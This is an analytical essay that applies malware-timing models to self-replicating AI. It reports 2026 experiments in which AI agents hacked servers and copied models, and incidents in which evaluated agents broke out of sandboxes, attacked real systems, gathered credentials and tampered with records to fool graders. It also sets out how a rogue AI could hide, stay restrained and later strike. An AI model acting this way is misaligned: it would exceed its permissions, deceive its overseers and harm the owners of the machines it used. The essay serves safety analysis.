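The end date looks like the model's least realistic assumption, because most attackers do not know when their access will end. Some malware does have an end date. Eshghi and colleagues note that Stuxnet was due to stop working in June 2012.

A small change to the model shows that an attacker can have reason to strike even without a deadline. Suppose the worm could kill all its hosts instantly, and the attacker cared only about how many died. Until then, each infected machine infects βS others per unit of time, where S is the share of machines still susceptible, and owners clean infected machines at rate b. With the example's numbers, when S is 80%, the worm gains 0.48 machines for every 0.1 it loses, so the attacker does better to wait. Once S falls to b/β, or one in six, the number of infected machines stops growing and begins to shrink, so the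 attacker kills the most machines by striking then.

If owners never cleaned or patched anything and there were no deadline, the same attacker would lose nothing by waiting another day and might never strike. Delayed harm therefore requires something that makes further waiting worse for the attacker, such as clean-up, the risk of discovery or an event outside the network.

### Defenders who respond

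Both papers assume that owners patch at fixed rates, even when machines start failing in large numbers, and that the attacker knows those rates. Khouzani and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive defence, or an attacker who didn't know the rates, could only make the attack less damaging, so their result is an upper limit on the damage.

A quicker response can make the attacker more or less patient, depending on what triggers it. If the first deaths would cause everyone to patch, the attacker has more reason to avoid early killings and then strike everywhere at once. But if defenders can find the infection while it is still harmless, waiting becomes riskier, and the attacker may do better to strike early.

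*A Dynamic Game Solution to Malware Attack*, by Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman, lets the defender choose too. The network can change how fast it distributes patches and how many messages its machines accept, and each side plans for the other's best response. The paper calls the delayed attack "first amass, then slaughter", but its proof that this is the attacker's best strategy covers only the case where patches protect susceptible machines without curing infected ones, and the attacker cares about the number of dead machines only at the end.

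Outside that case, the best attack can look different. In one example, 30% of machines are infected at the start, and a dead machine causes twice as much damage per hour as an infected one. Killing a machine early means more hours of the greater damage, so the worm starts killing at once. When the network relaxes its limits on communication, the worm stops killing, infects the machines it can now reach, and soon starts killing again. A pause in the damage would therefore be poor evidence that the attacker had finished.

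An attacker who plans to strike later also needs the infection to last. *GTI-mSEMP Framework* (2026) simulated a network of about 1,000 machines. The infection settled at around 100 machines when the attacker had the advantage, but died out when the defender did, which would leave the attacker no infected machines to use in a delayed strike.

### Spreading loudly before hiding

Hiding can slow an infection's spread, as killing hosts does. Khouzani and Sarkar note in *Maximum Damage Battery Depletion Attack in Mobile Sensor Networks* that malware which contacts more machines spreads faster but is easier to detect. Eshghi and colleagues studied this tradeoff with an attacker who has two versions of the same malware. Machines with the first version, called zombies, infect every susceptible machine they meet, and the network's defenders can see their traffic. Machines with the second version,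 called passives, infect no other machines and stay hidden.

The attacker directly controls a small, fixed set of machines and decides which version they pass on. If Z is the share of zombies and P the share of passives, the attacker tries to maximise

∫ [f(Z + P) − g(Z)] dt,

where f is the benefit from all infected machines and g is the cost of being visible. The best policy again has at most one switch. The attacker creates only zombies until a certain time and only passives after that. In the simulations this did about 10% better than the best fixed mixture of the two. If the attacker can also turn existing zombies into passives, that should begin at the same moment.

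This seems to reverse the order in the killing model, where the worm is mild first and harmful later. But in both models early infections have the most time to multiply, so the attacker delays whatever would slow the spread, which is killing in one model and hiding in the other. The worm still does harm in the hidden phase, since passives run malicious code just as zombies do.

The single switch still holds under one kind of adaptive defence, in which the network restricts contact between machines as it detects more zombies. But the defender follows a predetermined rule and cannot patch anything. Eshghi and colleagues argue that patching may not begin as soon as malware like Stuxnet starts to spread, because such a program is large and hard to understand. The no-patching assumption would be a bad one for a worm like Sasser, which defenders understood within days.

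### When to use a cyber weapon

In the models so far, the attacker's goal is equally important on every day before the end. Axelrod and Iliev consider a government whose need for an attack changes from year to year. The government has a way into a particular target's computers, which they call a resource, and using the resource may reveal it.

They define persistence as the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner does not use it now, and stealth as the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does. The stakes are what the owner would gain from using it this year. Because the owner knows the current stakes but only the probabilities of future ones, the best strategy is to set a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it.

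Let p be persistence, σ stealth, F the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G their average size when they do. Let w be the value today of a dollar next year. The value of the resource, V, is then

V = F(G + wσV) + (1 − F)wpV,

which gives

V = FG / [1 − wp + Fw(p − σ)].

This resembles the botnet operator's calculation. The attacker faces a risk of loss of 1 − p whether or not they use the access, like k in the lifetime-income formula, and using it adds p − σ to that risk.

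In their main example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. Suppose persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. If the owner acts on a 3 or higher, F is 2/3 and G is 4.5, so the resource is worth 3/(0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77. The table compares this with other thresholds. Its last column applies the same formula to a weapon kept for a crisis, for which the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, persistence is 1, and stealth is only 0.1.

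| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | Chance of acting each year | Value in the main example | Value of the crisis weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.47 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 83% | 5.75 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 67% | 5.77 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.43 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 33% | 4.58 | 21.6 |
| 6 | 17% | 2.94 | 22.7 |

In the main example, the owner should act in two years out of three. The owner of the crisis weapon should wait for a 6, which comes once every six years on average. Waiting is better because the weapon is likely to remain usable if it isn't used (high persistence), it is unlikely to work again once it is used (low stealth), and the stakes are occasionally large enough to justify the wait.

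Criminals who sell stolen card numbers face roughly the same stakes every day, so they gain nothing by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the best policy for them is to use their access as soon and for as long as possible, and think the same may be true of terrorists who simply want to cause harm. In this model, the profit motive gives attackers a reason to be impatient, and the most patient attackers are those who expect a few days to matter far more than the rest.

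The model is easier to illustrate than to test. Stuxnet relied on four unknown software flaws. If each had a 90% chance of remaining usable for another year, there was only a 66% chance that all four would, which is a reason to use it early. China's routine industrial espionage went ahead when the stakes were modest, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to either low persistence or high stealth. Because either explanation can be chosen after the event, the case is a weak test of the model. A commentator on a University of Kent blog objected that users must guess the probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure, including the effect of the attack.

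Some of the inputs have rough benchmarks. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks through unknown flaws. They also cite a finding that others independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws in two popular browsers over three years, which suggests that an unused flaw can last a long time. Persistence falls as more people search for flaws, which gives attackers reason to use what they have sooner.

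### What the access is for

Attackers who value future access to a machine, whether they are proxy sellers, spies or saboteurs waiting for a war, have reason to hide and to avoid damage that would give them away. How much harm they eventually do depends on what they want the access for. Proxy sellers and spies want the machine to keep running indefinitely, whereas saboteurs want to be able to stop it on a particular day.

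Past restraint is therefore a poor way to tell spies from saboteurs. A spy with no interest in sabotage would do no damage in five years, but a saboteur holding the crisis weapon in the table would also do none about 40% of the time. So five quiet years multiply the odds that an intruder is a spy rather than a saboteur by only about 2.5. If a serious enough crisis comes once in 20 years, the saboteur stays quiet for five years 77% of the time, and those quiet years are even weaker evidence.

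The choice of targets can reveal more. US agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose partly from its interest in organisations such as water utilities, whose networks hold few secrets worth stealing but can give access to the controls for pumps and valves. That inference is uncertain, because a government may want to know how a rival's grid works without having decided to attack it. The intruders themselves may not know whether anyone will ever order them to use their access.

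## What a self-replicating AI would cost its hosts

A spy's implant or a proxy seller's program can sit on a machine for years and use almost none of its computing resources. An AI replicator, an AI system that can set up working copies of itself on other machines, needs much more because some computer has to run the AI. How much it burdens a host depends first on whether the AI runs on that host or on another computer.

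### Carrying a model or borrowing one

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, take up gigabytes. To act on a computer, the model also needs a harness, which is ordinary software that carries out its commands and returns the results to it, and a prompt, the written instructions for the task. The harness and prompt can be a few text files.

A self-replicating AI that carries its own weights copies everything it needs to run onto each host. Each copy then works without outside help, so defenders have to find and disable every one. Running the model uses the host's memory, processor time and electricity, and the host's owner may notice the loss of any of them.

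A text-only replicator copies just the harness and prompt, and sends its queries to a model that runs somewhere else. It takes little more from its host than a chat program does, so it could be as unobtrusive as a proxy botnet. Somebody still pays for the computing, though. The sellers of the x47.c botnet apparently offered to run up strangers' bills for AI services. A text-only replicator that used a stolen account would likewise leave the bill with the account's owner rather than its host. It would also depend on the company that runs the model, which could stop every copy at once by closing the account.

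### The 2026 experiments

Three teams tested AI replicators in 2026. In each case people built the AI to spread or instructed it to, so the results are evidence of what it can do but not of what it would do unprompted.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. Palisade put an AI agent on one machine and a website with a deliberate security flaw on another. The agent had to get into the second machine, copy a model to it and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The highest success rates came from servers with GPUs, the processors that data centres use to run AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), excluding four in which it refused. Claude Opus 4, released in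 May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 (6%).

Both versions of Claude copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that anyone can download. They could not copy themselves because they had no access to their own weights. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude can install a different model on a hacked server.

Some smaller open-weight models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and runs on one GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. At a one-in-three success rate, a chain of three copies would succeed about once in 27 attempts, so a single complete chain is weak evidence of reliability. But a replicator can spread even if many chains fail, as long as the average copy makes more than one other copy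 before someone removes it.

In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, described a worm that combines the two designs. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built it around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. When the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs the model there. Copies on weaker machines carry only the harness and send their prompts to the model on a GPU that the worm has already seized.

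The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 Linux, Windows and smaller connected devices. It spread to 20.4 machines on average, through as many as seven generations of copies. It also exploited three flaws made public after the model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them. An older worm such as Slammer could use only the flaw its author had chosen, so patching that flaw stopped it.

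Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic studied much cheaper hosts in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which the company published on 12 October 2026. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

The researchers also bought 15 Android television boxes, the kind of device that made up most of Kimwolf. Each had 4 gigabytes of memory and cost about $55, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). The 26-billion-parameter model they wanted to run was too large for one box, so each box ran a piece of it. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is about 43 minutes for a page and a half of text.

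The researchers tested replication on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four of five trials. None of the other open-weight models they tested completed every step. The imitation devices hosted working models, but according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it.

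### What the simplifications leave open

All the targets were easier to attack than real ones. Air and colleagues acknowledge that each of their websites had one simple flaw, none of the usual defensive layers, and login details stored where real sites rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target. They expect finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this step. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control.

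In Anthropic's test, the machines accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the success rate as an upper bound. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs and that the researchers had told them to spread. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and that "even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline."

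Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a complete AI replicator running on television boxes. His objections matter less to how much a replicator would burden its host, because a model needs the same amount of memory and runs at the same speed however hard the device was to break into.

A bigger gap for that question is how soon someone would notice. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to cover its tracks or reduce its network traffic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such threats, therefore calls the worm stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation. The operator's calculation depends on how long a copy would last on a machine with an attentive owner, which is still guesswork.

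### Moving the weights

The Slammer worm fit in a single packet. A self-replicating AI has to send its weights, a file millions of times larger, to every new host unless the host can download them elsewhere. The table shows how long this takes at 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home connection. For example, five gigabytes is 40,000 megabits, which takes 2,000 seconds to send.

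| What the replicator sends | Size | Time at 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 0.15 milliseconds |
| Harness and prompt (illustrative) | 100 kilobytes | 0.04 seconds |
| Compressed model with 1 billion parameters | 768 megabytes | 5 minutes |
| Compressed model with about 9 billion parameters | 5 gigabytes | 33 minutes |
| Large model | 100 gigabytes | 11 hours |

Transferring Qwen3.5-122B, which is about 119 gigabytes, would take 13 hours at about 20 megabits per second. Each replication in the Palisade tests took only 30 to 60 minutes. Moving 119 gigabytes in an hour requires more than 260 megabits per second, but in the main tests both machines were separate compartments on the same physical server, so the weights an agent copied between them never crossed the internet. The chain from Canada to India did send weights over the internet, but it used a smaller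 model and ran between data centres.

Some agents avoided the transfer between hosts by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Air and colleagues had not suggested this, and saw it most often with Claude Opus 4.6. Downloading from Hugging Face means the sending machine doesn't have to upload the weights, and traffic from a well-known site is less suspicious than a huge file from an unfamiliar server. But the receiving machine still has to download the whole file, and Hugging Face could remove it.

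Whether a large transfer exposes the replicator depends on the host. Moving 100 gigabytes between two servers used for AI work is routine. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a model spreading between household devices would be easier to spot, because it would send large files between devices that do not normally communicate. Internet providers could detect this and quarantine the affected customers.

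But the volume alone might not prompt anyone to act. Benjamin Hatton's customers kept their infected television boxes even after their provider told them that the boxes were moving terabytes a day, and one 5-gigabyte copy is half a percent of a terabyte. A replicator could also attract less attention by sending its weights more slowly. At one megabit per second, the 5-gigabyte file would take 11 hours instead of 33 minutes.

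A self-replicating AI that carries its weights has a reason to keep each host running and avoid detection, at least until it has made a copy or two, because it copies itself slowly. The Witty worm could wreck machines as it spread because the average host infected another within about 17 minutes. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's researchers expect each copy on household devices to take a day or more. If owners or providers removed the average copy sooner than that, the population would shrink. The AI has less reason for restraint on fast servers. Qwen3.6-27B needed about an hour per attempt and succeeded in a third of them, so a copy would have to survive about three hours to replace itself, assuming it could find targets.

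A population of self-replicating AIs would also have to stay hidden for longer. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double in a matter of days. At three days per doubling, one device would become two million in about nine weeks, which is long enough for defenders to find the replicator, work out how it spreads and start closing the holes. Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable machine in ten minutes, before defenders could react. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make spreading harder and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

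### The least a host must give up

A botnet operator can reduce the exploitation level almost to zero. BADBOX 2.0, for example, had each television request about three advertisements an hour. A model can also work slowly, but its weights must be in memory while it works, and they take up the same space whether it writes one word or a thousand. Running a model on a host therefore sets a minimum exploitation level.

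The minimum can be high on a large server. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model's weights alone filled about 74% of that memory. In the first worked example for botnets, the best exploitation level was 0.5, at which a machine lasted 50 days before discovery. If filling 74% of the memory counts as a level of 0.74, the machine would last 31 days. Discovery would come almost three weeks sooner, but the replicator would get only about 7% less out of the machine in total.

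The owner of such a server has good reason to look for the cause. Renting two of these GPUs costs $5 to $8 an hour, so a replicator that used them fully would take $120 to $192 worth of computing a day. A television box is worth far less to a replicator. According to Stanciuc, a botnet of two million devices has about as much computing power as 40 of the same GPUs, which at those rental prices is worth between a tenth and a fifth of a cent per device per day. By comparison, Cutwail's operators made about three to eight cents a day from each machine by sending spam.

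A replicator that needs computing power would therefore do much better with 20 two-GPU servers than with two million television boxes. The boxes would still be attractive because they are poorly secured and nobody could switch them all off from a single place.

### The price of a new host

A botnet operator's decision to spare a machine depends largely on how much it costs to replace. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI worm reduces the attacker's cost for each new infection to zero, because the victims supply the computing. This is true of money, but each new infection still takes up host computing time that the replicator could have used for something else.

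In the earlier example, restraint was both best and profitable only if a new machine cost between 12.5 and 25 days of a fully used machine's income. Qwen3.6-27B needed about three hours of a server's time per new copy, a hundredth of the lower figure. A copy might take a day or more on household devices, but that is still well below 12.5 days. On these rough numbers, a replicator would do best to use every host fully and replace the ones it lost.

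Search time could change this, because the three hours don't include finding a target, and few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. If finding one took two weeks of a server's time, restraint would become worthwhile. If it took more than 25 days, the average copy would not last long enough to replace itself, and the population would decline even with restraint. These thresholds depend on made-up loss rates, but the scarcity of hosts would matter whatever the rates, as it does for botnets.

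In the Toronto design, how much the worm loses when an owner cleans a machine also depends on the machine. A camera that carries only a harness is easy to replace. A GPU machine may answer questions for many other copies, which would have to find another model or stop working if it were cleaned. Protecting that machine would therefore benefit the worm much more. But every copy that relies on it adds to its load, so the most valuable hosts would be the most heavily used.

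### Making the burden smaller

The most obvious way to reduce the burden on a host is to run a smaller model. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tested one with a billion parameters on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model used at most 1.3 gigabytes and wrote 13 tokens a second. The computer warmed from 54 to 68 degrees and kept doing its normal work. Someone who did not know about the model would have had little reason to suspect it.

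It was also not very capable. Saxton told it that it could control three devices and must refuse requests for any others, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list. A version with four billion parameters would probably have done better, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes and the computer had only 3 to spare. This was one evening's test with six prompts, but it illustrates a conflict between being unnoticeable and being able to spread. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them.

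That conflict is likely to become less severe. Zhou and Freeman expect a small model to match GLM-5.2's performance in their tests by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They also found that weak models can improve without any change to their weights. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

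Splitting a model between devices lowers the burden on each. When 15 boxes shared a model with 26 billion parameters, each held fewer than two billion. But the boxes have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model and creates more traffic for a provider to notice. The model also presumably stops when any one box drops out. If owners unplugged or replaced 1% of boxes a day, a group of 15 would lose one about once a week.

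A replicator could also work only when the owner is away, as some cryptocurrency miners do. A computer that is idle for 16 hours a day would still provide two-thirds of its capacity, and it would run at its usual speed when the owner returned. This helps less on GPU servers, because people who pay several dollars an hour for a machine try to keep it busy and may check what it did overnight.

With enough money, a replicator could run its model on a rented GPU instead of on infected machines. A GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. If each infected machine earned as much as Cutwail's did, 300 to 1,600 of them would cover the rent. Those machines would carry only small programs that made money from spam or proxy traffic, so they could be as lightly used as any in a quiet botnet, whatever the size of the model. However, the rental company could find the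 model and switch it off, a risk that a replicator avoids if it keeps its weights on the machines it infects.

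## Would a rogue AI's goals keep it restrained?

A replicator that needs hours or days to make each copy has to keep its hosts running for at least that long. Whether it would keep them running for months or years depends on its goals. No one has reported finding a rogue AI population on other people's machines, so the evidence consists of arguments about goals and a few incidents and experiments from 2026.

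The case for restraint has four premises:

1. The AI needs computers that other people control.
2. Harm to those computers leads people to remove it.
3. It gains from keeping its access to them.
4. It can foresee which conduct would cost it that access, and can hold back.

If all four premises are true, the AI does best to avoid harm that would expose it, though it still has no reason to avoid harm that nobody will trace. The four are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were. An AI might also do little harm for unrelated reasons, such as having a task that needs few machines or training that left it unwilling to hurt people.

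### Whether it needs other people's computers

An AI might pay for its computing instead of stealing it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, describes an AI that leaves its developer's servers and rents processors elsewhere (ABC News, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026). Such an AI could treat infected machines as disposable, because losing them would not stop it from running.

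But renting only replaces many owners with a few companies, any of which can close the account. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who calls the need for models and computing "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Lee reasons that the seller of a commercial model can cut off an attacker, while an attacker who uses an open model has to pay for the computing. His point about open models is doubtful, since the Toronto worm ran its model on its victims' GPUs. Either way, the AI needs someone else's hardware, so this premise seems to hold for now. It would fail for an AI that had its own data centres and could keep them running without human help.

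### Whether harm leads to removal

An incident at OpenAI offers a rough test. In July 2026, agents the company was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public models. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but they turned a server that supplied software packages into a shared message board and a route to the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

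Many of them had exercises with no solution. They had found a shortcut to the answers but believed the grader would also check their method, and they hoped to find clues about the grader on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's grader did not check their method, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The events before the attack bear more directly on removal, because the agents broke rules for weeks but lost their message board only after overloading its server. They had been leaving messages there since 12 May. On 4 July, 53 days later, their traffic overloaded the server, and within days OpenAI's repairs wiped the messages. A team at the company had noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know what these meant.

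That fits the premise, but the agents had a new board by 8 July. A loss so easily repaired gives an AI little reason to be careful, just as cheap replacements gave Cutwail's operators little reason to spare their machines. Unusual use of login credentials, rather than damage, triggered the final alarm on 19 July.

The premise is also weak because few people would knowingly leave a self-copying AI in place, however little harm it had done, although some owners keep an infected television box because it gives them free films. If security companies searched every machine, they might find restrained copies as well as heavy users. When copies lose machines regardless of how they behave, heavy use becomes more attractive, as in the botnet example. Heavy users would probably still be easier to find, so restraint would keep some of its value, but a vigorous search could make the surviving copies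 less restrained.

### Whether it gains from later access

Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that some of the same means are useful for very different goals. An AI trying to prove theorems and one trying to make money can both achieve more if they keep running, keep their goals unchanged and gain resources. These means are called instrumental goals. The argument applies to any AI whose choices tend to bring about some result, even if it has no feelings or fear of death.

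Some behaviour in 2026 fits this. During a hacking exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to get an email address. To buy the number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. Some of OpenAI's agents gathered access and credentials that might help the group but were of no use in their own exercises.

However, an agent has reason to protect its access only while it still has a goal to pursue. METR found that one agent coordinating hundreds of others appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. The recruiters persuaded these agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own exercises but might teach the group something. An agent that is about to stop anyway has little to lose, like a botnet operator who expects to be arrested.

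The same behaviour also shows that a copy may act for the group rather than for itself. An AI population with a lasting goal could have good reason to protect itself as a whole, but very little reason to protect any particular copy or host. The premise therefore supports the kind of restraint that Maxwell had reason to show, and the Seattle hospital was still harmed in his case.

### Whether it can hold back

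In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public collection of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

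Anthropic identified two faults in the models' behavior. They tended to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm, which Anthropic called recklessness, and their reasoning was biased toward reading the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong signs that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs, it acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

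These results are a bad sign for the fourth premise. An AI that explains away evidence of harm may also explain away evidence that someone is about to catch it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its successors did better, but still took one about 30% of the time.

But an AI that ignores harm to others may still avoid danger to itself. METR found that OpenAI's agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. Yet they waited when one agent asked the rest to hold off while it prepared to copy data, so they could restrain themselves when it helped the attack. The argument for restraint depends only on this self-interested kind, and AIs that show it could still do great harm later.

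Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents. This counts against the idea that those models were secretly protecting a plan of their own. It also means they did not try to avoid being caught, which a restrained replicator would have to do. OpenAI's agents did tamper with parts of their own records, but in the reasoning METR read, the aim was always to fool the automatic grader rather than people.

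### An AI that lives on income

If a replicator has to earn money to rent its computing, it faces the same choices as a criminal and should make them the same way. It should use television boxes quietly for a long time, steal quickly from PCs and extort organisations that can pay. In the earlier ransomware example, an attack on a company was worth $80,000 on average before costs, enough to rent a GPU at $48 a day for about four and a half years.

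A daily bill also makes patience harder. If a rogue AI earns $40 a day from quietly using its hosts but pays $48 a day in rent, it will eventually run out of money however long the hosts last. It would do better to attempt a ransom, even a risky one, than to preserve an income that doesn't cover its rent. A botnet owner with savings could instead wait for prices to improve.

This account would be hard to defend if an AI that plainly needed money left a company's files alone when it could safely lock them and collect a ransom, or if it destroyed files without offering any way to pay. In either case, something other than income would be driving its behavior.

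### An AI with long-term aims

An AI whose goal lies years ahead has the most to lose from early discovery, so it should be the quietest of all, but it may not stay quiet. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak because resistance would fail, then attacks once it is strong enough to win. The AI's goal doesn't have to change for this to happen, because cooperating early and attacking later both serve the same goal.

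Suppose such an AI has a 10% chance of succeeding if it strikes today, and another day of growth would raise this to 10.5%. If defenders have a 2% chance of finding it during that day, waiting gives it a 0.98 × 10.5%, or 10.3%, chance of success, so it should wait. Later, a day of growth might raise its chance only from 50% to 50.5%. With the same 2% risk of being found, waiting would give it a 49.5% chance, so it should strike. As in the models of delayed harm, the AI spares its hosts only while the benefit of growth outweighs the risk.

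A restrained AI would not inevitably turn to attack. If it expects always to need people's computers, it may have reason never to disable them. It may also find that bargaining or earning money is a less risky way to get what it wants than fighting. Instrumental goals give it a reason to gain resources, but they do not make attack the best way to gain them.

Like spies and saboteurs, an AI with long-term plans could look permanently peaceful while it stayed quiet early on, though its choice of targets might give it away. Repeated, conspicuous damage that gained the AI nothing would be evidence against long-term planning, as would passing up safe chances to extend its access. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, which is some evidence about those models but very little about a more capable one that could hide its aims.

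### An AI that wants to finish soon

A deadline weakens the case for sparing a host, because time after the deadline is worthless. Suppose an AI has T days left to work and cannot replace a lost machine. With the exploitation level x and the loss rates k and a from the botnet example, the amount of work it can expect from one host is

x(1 − e^(−(k + ax²)T)) / (k + ax²).

The table uses the same illustrative loss rates as before, k = 0.01 and a = 0.04. One unit of work is what a fully used machine does in a day.

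| Time left | Expected work at half use | Expected work at full use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 days | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 30 days | 11.3 | 15.5 |
| 90 days | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| No deadline | 25.0 | 20.0 |

An AI that uses half of its host's capacity gets more total work done than one that uses all of it only if the task lasts more than about 11 weeks. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. On that timescale, an AI that uses only half would lose nearly half the work and gain almost nothing.

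An AI in a hurry can leave alone anything that isn't in its way, and it should stop when the task is done, though it may not know when that is. OpenAI's agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answers they needed, because they were unsure whether the grader would accept those answers. A task that looks short can therefore keep an AI busy for a long time without giving it a reason to plan for the long term.

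The incidents of 2026 resemble this case most. We would expect such an AI to make heavy use of whatever its task requires and to show little interest in the hosts afterwards. If it slowed down to protect its hosts when time was short, or maintained its access long after it had finished, that would be evidence of some further aim.

### A varied population under selection

A population of self-replicating AIs could become more or less restrained even if no copy planned it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems can evolve, because evolution requires only that systems vary, that later versions inherit features of earlier ones, and that some features spread better than others. He was mainly concerned with competition between companies and armed forces, which he expected to favour AIs that deceive people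 and gain power, but the same reasoning applies to AIs that spread on their own.

Suppose one lineage (a copy and all its descendants) doubles every three days and attracts a lot of attention, while another doubles every four days and stays quiet. If each starts with one copy, after 60 days the loud lineage has about a million copies and the quiet one about 33,000. If defenders then remove 99.9% of the loud lineage and half of the quiet one, about 1,000 loud copies and 16,000 quiet ones remain. Selection favours the loud lineage while the population is growing freely, as it favours virulent parasites early in an epidemic, but it favours the quiet lineage after defenders respond.

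This prediction depends on defenders removing a larger share of the conspicuous lineage than of the quiet one. If they close a security hole that both lineages use, they may remove the same share of each, and the quiet lineage gains no advantage. The prediction would be wrong if repeated selective clean-ups left the survivors as conspicuous as before.

A rogue AI population may also vary too little for selection to act on. Copying a file of weights normally produces an exact duplicate, and an AI that wants to preserve its goals has a reason to check its copies for errors. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents built on the same model behave very similarly. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their version of a project the same name. Differences could still come from the notes that copies leave for their successors, changes to their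 instructions, or several different models being loose at once. Selection would probably act faster between models than between copies of one model.

### One lineage's noise and everyone's clean-up

A quiet lineage can lose its hosts because of what another lineage does. This may have happened to quiet botnets when Blaster kept restarting computers and administrators lost patience. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym runs and quarantined the weights of the main model involved. That ended the work of every copy of the model, including any that had taken no part in the attack.

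Suppose a conspicuous act gains one lineage g, and raises the chance of a general clean-up by p. If the clean-up would cost each of N lineages V, the act pays for the lineage that does it when

g > pV,

but it benefits the population as a whole only when

g > NpV.

With 50 lineages, a p of 1% and a V of 100, the lineage responsible for the act loses 1 on average, and the whole population loses 50. A lineage that gains 5 from the act will therefore go ahead, even though the total loss is ten times the gain. DarkSide had the same problem with the affiliate that attacked Colonial Pipeline.

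Even very careful lineages could undermine one another. If each of 100 lineages has a 1% chance per month of provoking a worldwide clean-up, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is 63%, or about 3.3% a day. In the botnet example, a 3% daily risk of losing everything was enough to make full use of hosts the best choice. Each lineage would then have a reason to exploit its hosts while it could, which would make a clean-up even more likely.

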